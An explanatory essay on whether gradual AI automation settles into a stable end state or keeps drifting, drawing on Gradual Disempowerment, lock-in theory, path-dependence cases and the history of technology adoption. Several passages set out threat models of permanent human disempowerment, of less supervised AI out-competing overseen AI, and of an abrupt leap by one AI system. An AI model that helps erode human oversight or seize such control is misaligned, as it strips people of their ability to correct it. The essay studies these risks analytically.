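# Would gradual AI automation lead society to a stable end state or to continuing drift?

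## What would count as an end state, and what as drift?

Gradual AI automation is the step-by-step transfer of work and decisions from people to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Companies, public offices and households each decide which tasks to hand over, without an overall plan. Economists, historians, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about where this leads. Some expect a lasting arrangement of work, income and power. Others expect change that never settles, or change that ends in a condition people can no longer undo.

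Research on this question as a distinct topic is recent. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that small improvements in AI could add up to a permanent loss of human influence without any seizure of power. Researchers have also held a series of workshops on "post-AGI civilizational equilibria". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do roughly everything a person can. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and helped convene the July 2025 workshop, said in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that "there is still basically no plan or positive vision out there". The organisers of the third workshop were still asking, in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2026), which good stable states people might hope to reach.

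### A path of small decisions

Late in 2025 Kern Family Health Care, a health plan in Bakersfield, California, started using an AI program to phone members whose public health insurance was due for renewal. The program had made more than 800,000 calls by the time KFF Health News published *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns*. The software cost about $370,000, while the plan estimated that using human callers would have required 40 full-time hires and cost $2.4 million. Its officials said that no worker had lost a job. A few other health insurers use the same software.

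Public offices are taking similar steps. TechRadar's *UK Government department to use AI in benefits claims* reported that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was seeking a conversational AI agent to route benefit calls, on a contract worth up to £23.4 million that would run from July 2026 to July 2030. The US Postal Service received about 60,000 calls a day and could answer perhaps 45,000, so it turned to AI to handle more calls without adding staff. FedTech's *Federal Agencies Turn to AI to Transform Contact Centers at Scale* (2026) reports that an AI assistant at the US Department of Labor now takes simple questions and some of the referrals that once needed a person.

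Citizens can also use AI to deal with government. Amy Gleason, who runs the U.S. DOGE Service, described in MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services* how her own AI agent found out why a tax refund was stuck, uploaded the missing utility bill and phoned the city. People may give up supervising AI, too. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

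Every buyer here had a local reason, usually a backlog or a budget. This is an *incremental path*, a transformation made up of many separate AI deployments, with no sudden takeover and no central plan.

Whether such a path has reached an end state depends on what is measured. The share of calls that AI handles could stop rising, either because AI handles them all or because the rest need a person, while staffing, liability for wrong decisions and public trust in the office kept changing. Or the software could change every year while the number of jobs and the rules of entitlement stayed the same.

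### Stable in what respect, and for how long?

Bostrom (2009) pointed out in *The Future of Humanity* that the long-run future is a manageable subject only if we pick out some of its features and ignore the rest. At least five features matter for AI automation: technology, incomes, institutions, who holds power, and values. Any of them can stabilize while the others keep changing. For example, Kulveit and colleagues note that the US labour share, the fraction of national income that pays for work, stayed near 60% for over a century while machines took over weaving, washing and arithmetic.

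Even for a single feature, "unchanged" is ambiguous. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) noted in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* that a continuing status quo could mean continuity in the state of civilisation, in its trends, or in the way those trends change. If AI took over two more percentage points of office work every year for thirty years, the trend would stay constant even though office work would have changed greatly.

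*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the most careful definition of stability. It calls a feature very stable if an extremely well-informed observer would give it a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. This observer has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats things like the weather as chance. The paper adds that a feature can be stable against some disturbances but not others, like an institution that only certain people's decisions can alter. Similarly, an *end state* is a condition of society whose named features persist with high probability over a stated period. A claim that society "will stabilise" is too vague to check unless it specifies the features and the period.

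A society can keep changing and still be in a persistent state. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a society that keeps moving, but only within a narrow range of trajectories, such as boom-and-bust cycles. Political scientist Scott Page's *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (2005) allows for this because it treats an equilibrium as a long-run distribution of outcomes. A process in equilibrium can therefore keep moving, as long as the odds of finding it in each condition have stopped changing.

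From here on, *equilibrium* has its narrower economic sense of a state in which no participant can gain by changing only its own behavior. It is stable if small disturbances die out. Suppose every insurer has automated its calls, and any one insurer that went back to human callers would only raise its own costs. That is an equilibrium, even if most of the insurers' members would rather talk to a person. It is an end state only if the costs that sustain it last for the stated period, and a new technology may change them next year.

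*Drift* is continuing change that no one chose and that nothing pulls back towards a fixed point. It can be undirected, as when a text changes slightly each time someone copies it, or selection can push it in one direction. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to lose ground to companies that give AI more control, so that less supervised work spreads even if no manager prefers it. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of farming, which brought people together in larger groups and so favoured hierarchy over egalitarian values.

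Random and systematic shifts in AI systems' values also call for different remedies. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could cancel out random shifts by having many of its AI systems judge a question independently and taking the majority vote. This would not correct for a pressure that pushes all of the systems' values in the same direction.

*Path dependence* means that the long-run outcome depends on early events that could have gone otherwise. The economic historian Paul David tied the idea to probability theory in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000). In his account, a path-dependent process cannot "shake free" of its history, whereas in other processes the starting point eventually stops mattering. Page showed that history can shape every year without affecting the long run, so it is easy to find path dependence where there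 is none. Which insurer automates first may decide who prospers this decade, but if all of them eventually automate, the order won't have changed the long-run outcome.

### Three small models

Some arithmetic can illustrate the differences for any measurable feature, such as the share of benefit decisions that a person reviews. We assume that yearly shocks to the feature are independent of one another, and we choose the unit so that a typical shock has size 1 (a standard deviation of 1).

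In a *random walk*, next year's value is this year's value plus a new shock. The variances of independent shocks add up, so the spread of possible positions never stops widening. After t years it is √t times the one-year spread, which is 10 times after a century and 20 times after four centuries. A society would behave like this if each government adjusted the review rules from wherever the last one had left them, with no original standard to return to.

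With a *restoring pull*, 90% of each year's deviation carries over to the next year, and a new shock is added. The variance V then settles where V = 0.81V + 1, which gives V ≈ 5.3 and a spread of about 2.3. The effect of any single shock halves in roughly seven years. The feature still moves every year, but the range of its likely values stops growing.

After a surge of AI-written paperwork, the number of requests to a public service could return to its old level while fairness of access settles at a new one. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 potential cases across 11 jurisdictions in which AI may have increased demand for a public service. Some German social courts attribute a 55% rise in their 2025 caseload largely to AI-generated claims, and the Australian government has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information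 requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect such responses to stop most of the surges, but warn that fees and similar obstacles, the quickest remedy, often make access less equal.

The last model is a *trap*, a condition that society can enter but never leave. If the chance of entering is 1% each year, the chance of staying out for a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of having entered is therefore about 63% after one century, and it rises to about 95% after three. Human extinction is the clearest example. The "effectively irreversible" loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear would be another.

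Finnveden and colleagues apply this reasoning to stability in general, arguing that a society with some fixed yearly probability of entering a stable state should be expected to end up in one. This conclusion depends heavily on the probability staying fixed. If the 1% halved every decade because people learned to see the danger, the total probability would level off at about 18%.

Real records are too short to tell these cases apart. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, about four years ago. After four years, the random walk has a spread of 2.0 and the process with a restoring pull has a spread of 1.7. Nobody can measure that spread, because there is only one society to observe. Selection is just as hard to detect. If it adds a steady push of 0.2 a year to the random walk, the total push after four years is 0.8, well within the noise, and it takes 25 years to match the spread. A society with a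 1% yearly risk of falling into the trap has a 96% chance of avoiding it for four years, so avoiding it that long is very weak evidence that the society is safe.

Longer records help, but they can also mislead. Bostrom warns that an apparent direction in history may be only a local pattern, such as the rising half of a cycle. The opposite mistake is to assume that past turbulence must continue. Forethought gives the example of a roulette wheel, on which the ball jumps about unpredictably but always comes to rest in one slot. A record of the jumps alone would not show that the ball will settle, so one has to know how the wheel works. For society, this means asking what, if anything, pulls a feature back, what pushes it, and which changes people could still reverse.

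### Four candidate answers

Society might reach the same end state whatever route it takes. Finnveden and colleagues list three claims of this type about the very long run: that humanity almost certainly goes extinct, that Darwinian pressure drives intelligent life towards maximal reproductive fitness, or that moral reflection reliably leads it to some particular higher goal. Chance may still determine the route. David calls a random process with a single inescapable state "pre-destined", because its final position is settled from the outset. On this view, the far future could be easier to forecast than the near future. Bostrom compares it to a traveller whose location after one hour is hard to predict, but who will predictably have reached her destination after five.

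*Society could settle into one of several end states, depending on early events.* If the trap in the last model is split into two, each with a 0.5% yearly chance of entry, society still has a 63% chance of settling within a century, but at the start nobody can predict which trap it will enter better than by tossing a coin. A society can therefore be likely to settle even when its end state is hard to predict. David also separates settling from predictability in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, noting that path-dependent models vary widely in how predictable they are. Finnveden and colleagues defend a version of this answer, arguing that AGI would make it feasible to stabilise many features of society for millions of years, in many different forms.

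*Endless drift* means that the next thousand years never become predictable. A closed system with finitely many possible states must, as Bostrom observes, eventually stop in one of them or start repeating itself, so its drift cannot literally be endless. But humanity has existed for far too short a time to have run through its possible states, so "endless" can only sensibly mean longer than any period anyone cares to specify. Finnveden and colleagues think endless drift is unlikely.

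*Drift that ends in a trap.* Society wanders, or selection pushes it, until it enters a state it cannot leave. Gradual disempowerment has this form: people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, and at some point lack the means to win it back. This differs from the previous picture of several destinations in timing, because the effects of early events may disappear completely and what matters is where society stands when it becomes trapped. With only one trap and unlimited time, this picture becomes the same as "one destination". Over a single century the two still differ greatly, because at a 1% yearly risk of entering the trap, more than a third of such societies would still be outside it.

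The answer need not be the same for every feature of society. Technology might reach the same state whichever path it took, while the distribution of power might depend on who moved first.

All four answers assume that change arrives in moderate steps. They don't cover an abrupt leap, in which one developer or AI system outpaced everyone else within months. In the model with a restoring pull, a shock of size 50 would take about thirty years to shrink to ordinary variation, assuming the institutions that provide the pull survived it. After such a leap, the outcome would depend mostly on who controlled it. This limitation is serious because Forethought considers it more likely than not that advanced AI would bring explosive technological progress, with society going through many developments in years or decades.

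A stable end state could be good or bad. Kulveit and colleagues describe a thriving economy in which people stay materially comfortable but steadily lose their say over what it produces, and this condition could last. Finnveden and colleagues consider permanently fixing bad values a possible existential catastrophe, but they would be glad to see some basic human rights made permanent. The arrangement they find plausibly good would change only through a few processes that people endorse, such as democratic voting and moral reflection. Its procedures would be an end state, while the laws and values they produced could keep changing.

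## Does technology fix the destination, whatever route is taken?

People who think society will end up in the same place by any route usually give technology as the reason. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues for a strong version of this view. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water's arrival at the valley floor. The valley floor represents an economy where machines do virtually every job. On this view, whether companies build tools that assist workers or agents that replace them affects only how soon that economy arrives.

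This is a strong form of *technological determinism*, the view that technology follows a course of its own and largely shapes the society around it. The most detailed reply is Drago's *Technocalvinism*. Both sides gain if readers believe them. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by recruiting software engineers. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is working on the kind of AI he recommends, models that each serve a single person.

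### The case for one destination

Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues call the resulting web of dependencies a tech tree, and argue that people discover it rather than design it. Hardly anyone disputes the dependencies, but they don't determine which technology people develop next, because many are possible at any given moment. For example, Drago argues that nothing forces people to develop methods of cyberattack before methods of defence.

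Barnett and colleagues answer that once a step becomes possible, someone soon takes it. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same electrolytic process for smelting aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton considered such multiple discoveries the normal pattern in science and thought one-off discoveries were the ones that needed a special explanation. In AI, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained it in 2022.

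These cases are good evidence that the individual inventor hardly matters. If Hall had died young, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. The cases are weaker evidence that the technology was inevitable, because Hall and Héroult could draw on the same chemistry and sell to the same kind of industry. Drago makes a similar point about AI. Google chose to publish the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and donors funded OpenAI's start as a nonprofit without expecting a return. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can check that figure, but the two-year gap before GPT-4 doesn't refute it, because it starts only after years of investment had produced the computers.

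Isolated civilisations are a better test. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for over 10,000 years. Spaniards and Aztecs both irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities on grids around public squares and used currency. Both also had a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a standing professional army. These similarities are probably the most important evidence in the essay, because they include institutions as well as tools. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, much as vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved camera-like eyes.

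Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Some historians blame a lack of draught animals, but he notes that people can push carts themselves, and that the Incas used llamas to carry cargo but not to pull anything. He adds that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states. These are counterexamples to the claim that all societies develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. They are weaker evidence against the claim that every society eventually develops the same ones, though Drago objects that no evidence could ever count against that claim. Carts and states did eventually reach nearly everywhere, but often through trade, imitation or conquest, so their presence today doesn't show that each society would have invented them.

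Barnett and colleagues argue that people can successfully refuse a technology only where there is a good substitute or the payoff is slow. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas also produce electricity. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Likewise, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery failed because smugglers took the designs abroad, and the US government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. They accept that human cloning looks like an exception, but cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation.

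Drago considers this defence unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say afterwards that whatever people gave up must have lacked a decisive advantage. The claim becomes testable if they specify beforehand how large the advantage must be and how long a ban must hold. Over a few decades, the record is mixed. China kept silk-making from spreading westward for centuries, even though anyone who learned the technique could have made a fortune. Most countries have never built nuclear weapons, and the world's arsenals are well below their Cold War peak.

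The final step applies the argument to AI. A company that wants rooms cleaned can give each cleaner a better vacuum, but every room still takes up a person's time. If it instead builds robots that need no help, a thousand of them can clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues think that this applies to virtually every job, so AI that replaces people will eventually outcompete AI that assists them. Under *full automation*, meaning that machines can do every economically useful task at least as cheaply as people, the robot is clearly the better choice. How quickly companies would then switch is a separate question.

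Drago's main counterexample is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar power while it was too expensive to compete, producers learned from making more of it, and it became competitive with fossil fuels. He thinks AI tools that assist people could improve in the same way, since they have more potential customers than tools that replace whole workforces. But solar panels produce the same electricity as coal plants, whereas a cleaner assisted by AI still has to be in the room. Drago also relied on the weakness of AI agents in 2025, and this part of his case weakens as agents improve. He admits he can't guarantee success, and that assisting tools may not stay competitive at every task forever.

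### More careful forms of determinism

A determinist can make a much weaker claim than Barnett and colleagues do. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* describes Nick Bostrom's hypothesis that humanity will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, as long as research and development continue. Humanity would then approach *technological maturity*, the hypothetical point at which people have developed nearly every possible important technology. The conjecture doesn't specify when or in what order technologies will arrive, so the Aztecs' lack of carts doesn't count against it. A catastrophe or a permanent worldwide halt to research would prevent technological maturity. The conjecture also concerns only whether humanity obtains a capability, so a society that could clone people but never did would still fit it.

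Competition helps to explain why societies would use what they can build. People in each country may choose technologies for many reasons, including religion and taste. But if countries that adopt a powerful technology regularly conquer or outproduce the others, eventually every surviving country will have it. Technology could therefore determine the outcome worldwide over several centuries, even if people's choices determine what one country does over ten years.

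This argument holds only where military or economic competition is fierce and the technology gives a large advantage. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns faced little foreign pressure for over two centuries and did not industrialise. It industrialised within a few decades of the arrival of American warships in 1853. The stateless societies Drago describes also fit this pattern, since he says they lacked the kind of competition that produces states.

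AI plausibly meets both conditions today, but the intensity of competition can change. Bostrom points out that people now organise on a larger scale than they once did, which creates new opportunities for coordination. If humanity coordinated well enough, it could choose which technologies to develop, so a determinist has to argue that such coordination won't arrive in time. Beliefs also affect how hard people compete. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace a common argument for inevitability to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who claimed in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build superintelligent machines. Fisher and Severini warn that this belief could be self-fulfilling, because anyone who expects a rival to build AGI has a reason to build it first.

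Whether they are right depends on how developers would behave if they expected everyone else to show restraint. If each would then hold back, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what developers expect of each other. If even one capable developer would press ahead regardless, the others have to expect a race. Barnett and colleagues assume that someone would press ahead when they write that the only real choice is to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. Drago finds it telling that people who believed an outcome was inevitable, such as Karl Marx, still campaigned for it. That doesn't refute Barnett and colleagues, who have a reason to hasten even an inevitable outcome because they expect full automation to bring medical cures.

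Long-range forecasts of technology have a poor record. Fisher and Severini recount that the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal extraction, expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The forecaster Theodore Modis, who generally expects growth to level off, made the opposite mistake. He fitted a curve to early data on internet use and estimated that it would stabilise at around 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%. Modis did not present this as a rigorous forecast, but he misjudged the level even though he knew that the share of people online had to settle at or below 100%.

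### Processes that settle in unpredictable places

In the earlier model with two traps, nobody could predict which of two end states society would reach. Some processes have a whole range of possible end states. In one, an urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour.

After two draws, the chance of having drawn red twice is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of black twice is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. The possible numbers of reds remain equally likely after more draws. In any sequence of n draws with k reds and n − k blacks, the number of red balls in the urn before each red draw runs from 1 to k. The number of black balls before each black draw runs from 1 to n − k, and the total before each draw runs from 2 to n + 1. The probability of the sequence is therefore k!(n − k)!/(n +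 1)! in any order, where k! means 1 × 2 × ... × k. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, and multiplying the two expressions gives 1/(n + 1). This doesn't depend on k, so every number of reds from 0 to n is equally likely. As n grows, the red share becomes equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1.

The share nevertheless settles in every run. On average the next draw leaves it unchanged, and each new ball makes less difference than the one before. If the urn holds 100 balls and half of them are red, the final share will typically be within about 5 percentage points of one half (one standard deviation). With 10,000 balls, the margin is about half a point. Early draws matter most. A red ball on the first draw raises the chance that red ends up with a majority from 1/2 to 3/4. A new run would almost certainly settle at a different share, though someone who saw only the late draws might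 look for a force that holds the share where it is.

The urn is a model of adoption in which each newcomer copies a randomly chosen earlier adopter. Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) analysed a version in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives an example with numbers adapted from Arthur. Some adopters initially value technique A at 10 and technique B at 8, and the others have the reverse preference. Every ten adoptions of a technique make it worth 1 more to everybody. While the two techniques have similar numbers of adopters, people choose their favourite, and the gap in adoptions moves like a random walk. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, even people who initially preferred B value A more, so everyone chooses A from then on.

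If both kinds of adopter are equally common, it takes 400 adoptions on average for one technique to get 20 ahead, and either is equally likely to get there first. A mixed market therefore ends with one standard, but supply and demand alone don't determine which. Arthur concluded that the winner doesn't have to be efficient and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge it.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that people often get stuck with a bad standard. In another of Arthur's examples, technology B is at first worth only 4 to an adopter, against 10 for technology A, but improves three times as fast. Early adopters all pick A, although after 90 adoptions B would have been worth 31 and A only 19. Liebowitz and Margolis answered that B's owner could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. More generally, they expected people who could foresee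 a better standard to escape an inferior one if the benefits of switching exceeded the costs. Puffert, himself a party to this dispute, replies that people choosing a new technology usually can't foresee its payoffs. Even foresight may not help, because Arthur found that expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

### Keyboards, railways and coal wagons

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known case. Paul David argued in 1985 that it won largely because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Offices bought the machines that typists knew, so new typists learned the same layout. The rival Dvorak layout, introduced in the 1930s, was never widely adopted, although David cited experiments in which it performed much better. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that those experiments were dubious. The studies they preferred put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most,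 too little to pay for retraining. Puffert cites a later estimate of about 10% but accepts that switching probably wouldn't have paid. QWERTY is therefore decent evidence that chance can decide which standard wins, though it gives little support to the idea that chance can leave people with a terrible one.

Railway gauges have had larger effects. George Stephenson took the width of 4 feet 8½ inches from the coal tramways he had worked on near Newcastle, and more than half of the world's railway routes now use it. Most engineers would have chosen a broader gauge. Stephenson's rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert thinks the history of gauges everywhere would have been different if they had won. Other regions adopted other widths, and the gauge still changes at the border between France and Spain. When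 Puffert wrote, Spain had not converted its network because doing so would cost an estimated $5 billion.

Barnett and colleagues could accept all of this. Railways spread across the world whatever their gauge, and offices would have adopted typewriters with any reasonable keyboard layout. Perhaps chance determines the outcome only when the options are about equally good, and a much better option always prevails.

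Britain's coal wagons are a harder case for them. Collieries owned many of the small, badly braked wagons that carried coal by rail well into the twentieth century. The historian Peter Scott estimated that large modern wagons under the railways' control would have saved about 56% of operating costs. But the railways would have gained little until most of the old wagons were replaced, and regulations entitled the owners to compensation. The small wagons survived until the state nationalised both railways and collieries after the Second World War. Va Nee Van Vleck has defended them as efficient for small deliveries, so the size of the loss is disputed. If Scott is roughly right, though, rules about ownership kept a much better technology out of use for decades.

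This doesn't show that such cases are common. Puffert himself says nobody can yet assess how important path dependence is for the economy as a whole.

### What full automation would leave open

Even if all societies converge on the same tools, they may not converge on the same institutions, owners or values. When Bell and Gray both filed for the telephone on the same day, the patent office recorded Bell's filing as the fifth that day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth, and Bell received the patent. The world was very likely to get telephones around then, but that morning it was still unsettled who would own the rights.

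The same holds on a larger scale. Printing presses spread through sixteenth-century Europe, yet Saxony became Lutheran while Spain stayed Catholic. The United States and the Soviet Union both built nuclear weapons and space rockets, one with mostly private industry and the other with state ownership. A determinist can answer that competition eventually eliminated the Soviet system, but this took about seventy years, and the remaining countries still differ greatly in their tax systems, elections and property ownership.

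Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts more determinism than Drago does. Rice farming needs shared irrigation while wheat suits family farms, and Keller thinks such differences shape whole societies. Keller still argues that the route matters, though. Britain was bound to lose its empire, but the United States broke away quickly, Canada and Australia gained power gradually, and India's independence came with hundreds of thousands of deaths. These countries already differed before independence, so how they left explains only part of their differences now. Still, someone in 1770 who knew they would all become independent would have known very little about what they would be like.

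Full automation has the same limitation, because it specifies only what machines can do and at what cost. Two societies of 1,000 people could each have identical machines that produce goods worth 100,000 a year. In one, ten people own all the machines and receive 10,000 each, while everyone else depends on their generosity or on the state. In the other, everyone owns an equal share and receives 100. Either arrangement could last, the first if the owners spend part of their income protecting their property, and the second if the law forbids people to sell their shares.

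Barnett's own forecasts leave this open. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, he gave a two-in-three chance that wages would fall below subsistence level within 100 years. Mechanize has since argued that most people would live well anyway, because governments already redistribute a lot of income. That may be correct, but it is a prediction about politics, and the evidence on aluminium smelting and jet engines gives it no support.

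Technology could still determine which institutions societies end up with. Keller argues that governments which no longer need their citizens' labour would have less reason to treat them well. If governments also gained a competitive advantage by spending less on their people, societies might converge on harsh institutions as well as on the same machines. Whether that happens may depend on timing. Drago notes that ordinary people are a strong market for AI that assists them only while they have money to spend, so he wants those tools established before most jobs disappear. If he is right, the kind of delay that Barnett and colleagues concede is possible could affect who owns the machines when full automation arrives.

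## Does gradual automation run to completion?

Gradual automation becomes full automation only if companies and public agencies keep handing work to machines until hardly any is left for people. Adoption of a new technology usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. AI adoption could level off with nearly all work automated, or with far less.

### Start, speed and ceiling

The standard formula for such a curve is the logistic, y = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − a))), where y is the share of people who have adopted by year t. K is the ceiling, b is the speed, and a is the year of fastest growth, when adoption reaches half the ceiling. A later a means a later start. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) explains that the curve bends because growth depends on both how many people have already adopted and how much room is left below the ceiling.

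Early on, adoption is far below its ceiling, so the ceiling has almost no effect on the curve. Suppose 2% of firms use a technology in one year and 13% use it four years later. A curve with a ceiling of 100% fits these figures, and so does a slightly steeper curve with a ceiling of 50%. Halfway between the two dates, the curves give 5.2% and 5.4%, a difference far too small for a survey to detect. Ten years after the start, they give 75% and 45%.

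*Beyond S-curves* (2022) warns that a curve fitted only to early data is too uncertain to be of much use, and *Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies through patent social network* (2023) singles out the ceiling as especially unstable. Estimates of the ceiling also tend to be too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods that draws on 35,000 curves fitted to simulated data, reports that fitting programs often underestimate the ceiling because they flatten the curve as early as the data allow. Modis's estimate that internet use would stop at 72% was also too low.

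*Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* avoids this problem by setting the ceiling at the total number of cars on the road instead of estimating it. For AI, the ceiling would be the share of all work that organisations would eventually hand over. Nobody knows that share, and it may change. The logistic curve assumes a single wave of adoption, but an office that has stopped finding new uses for a chatbot may find many for an AI agent that can carry out a whole task.

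### Why earlier technologies took decades

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated when 15 major technologies reached 166 countries over the last two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies arrived faster, and in an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) found that this acceleration began long before the digital revolution. But the average is a poor guide to any one technology. In the draft, the average lag was 47 years with a standard deviation of 39, and differences between technologies accounted for more than half of the variance.

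These lags measure only how long a technology takes to arrive. It can then take decades more to spread through a country, as electric power did in American factories. Factories probably first ran machinery on electricity in 1883. Around 1900, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power that drove machines, and David (1990) estimated that it took roughly two more decades to reach half. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

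The delay occurred largely because existing factories still worked. A steam engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to rows of machines. Early buyers of electric motors mostly replaced the engine and kept the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, where a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, manufacturers gave each small group of machines its own motor, and eventually they gave one to each machine. They could then remove the shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order that materials moved through the plant.

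The main gains came only with this redesign. Manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to labour and capital for about three decades, and between 1919 and 1929 the rate rose above 5%. David and Wright don't credit electricity alone, because power also became cheaper and wages rose sharply after mass immigration from Europe ended. Adoption figures can be misleading. The Taftville mill already ran those looms on electricity by the 1890s, although little had changed on the factory floor.

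AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, took even longer to automate a single task, connecting calls. Its operators did this by plugging wires into a switchboard, and *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces how machines replaced them. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919, had converted 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and converted the last part in 1978, on an island off California with about 2,000 residents.

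AT&T was rich, knew the technology well and made its own equipment, but it had difficulty automating because almost everything else in the business depended on the operators. They timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who didn't know how to reach someone. In large cities a telephone number began with the name of an exchange, which nobody could dial until AT&T matched letters to the numbers on the dial. The company also had to rewire its exchanges, print new directories and teach the public to dial.

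Mechanical switching also saved far more in a large city than in a small town, because the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. A city with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible pairs. By 1940 mechanical switching had reached 98% of the 50 largest cities that Feigenbaum and Gross studied, but only 7% of those outside the largest 500. State-run telephone services took as long as AT&T, so AT&T's status as a regulated monopoly does not seem to explain its slowness. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991.

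In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, automation can stall at the first step. Each activity in a company combines a task of its own with a task that all activities share, such as connecting calls. Giving either task to a machine cuts the activity's cost by α/2. Doing both by hand or both by machine cuts it by β, because the two tasks then fit together. If the cost without any of these savings is 1, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the activity costs 0.8 when people do both tasks. Automating only the shared task raises the cost to 0.85, while automating both lowers it to 0.5.

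With these numbers, automating only the shared task makes things worse, even if the machine is free. Automating everything pays if the savings cover the cost of all the machines. A company that tried one change at a time would never start, even though a complete change might be very profitable. Work that people still do by hand may therefore be close to sudden automation, and a long period of flat adoption is weak evidence of a permanent limit. In most smaller cities, telephone companies switched all subscribers to dialling at once.

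### What happened to those who did the work

Farm work by horses is the standard example of a role that vanished. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. By then, tractors and trucks had taken over nearly all of their work. No other work employed horses on a comparable scale, and Americans now keep most of them for riding and sport. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1983 that human labour could go the same way.

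Most telephone operator jobs disappeared too, but the people affected had other options. When a city switched to dialling, the number of operators there fell by nearly half. Those who remained handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities that switched at different times and found that young women who entered the labour market later were no less likely to have a job. They worked in offices and in lower-skilled services, partly in new kinds of jobs. But operators who were already employed when their city switched were more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation or out of work ten years later.

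Electric motors replaced steam engines but did not replace most of the workers. Figures that Devine reproduces show that total hours worked in American manufacturing fell by about 5% between 1919 and 1929, while output grew by 64%. By 1953, hours were 41% higher than in 1919. Factory workers' tasks changed, but even after factories had almost entirely switched to electric motors, they were not close to fully automated.

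Machines could supply the muscle power of horses in almost every use at about the same time, but they took only one of the many jobs that a young woman could do in 1930. Comparing workers with horses is therefore reasonable only if AI becomes able to do the alternative jobs too. The historical curves can't show whether it will, because none of those machines was general enough. Estimating wages under full automation requires economic models.

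### AI adoption up to late 2026

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve within months, but adoption depends on how quickly people, organisations and laws adapt, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but their use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

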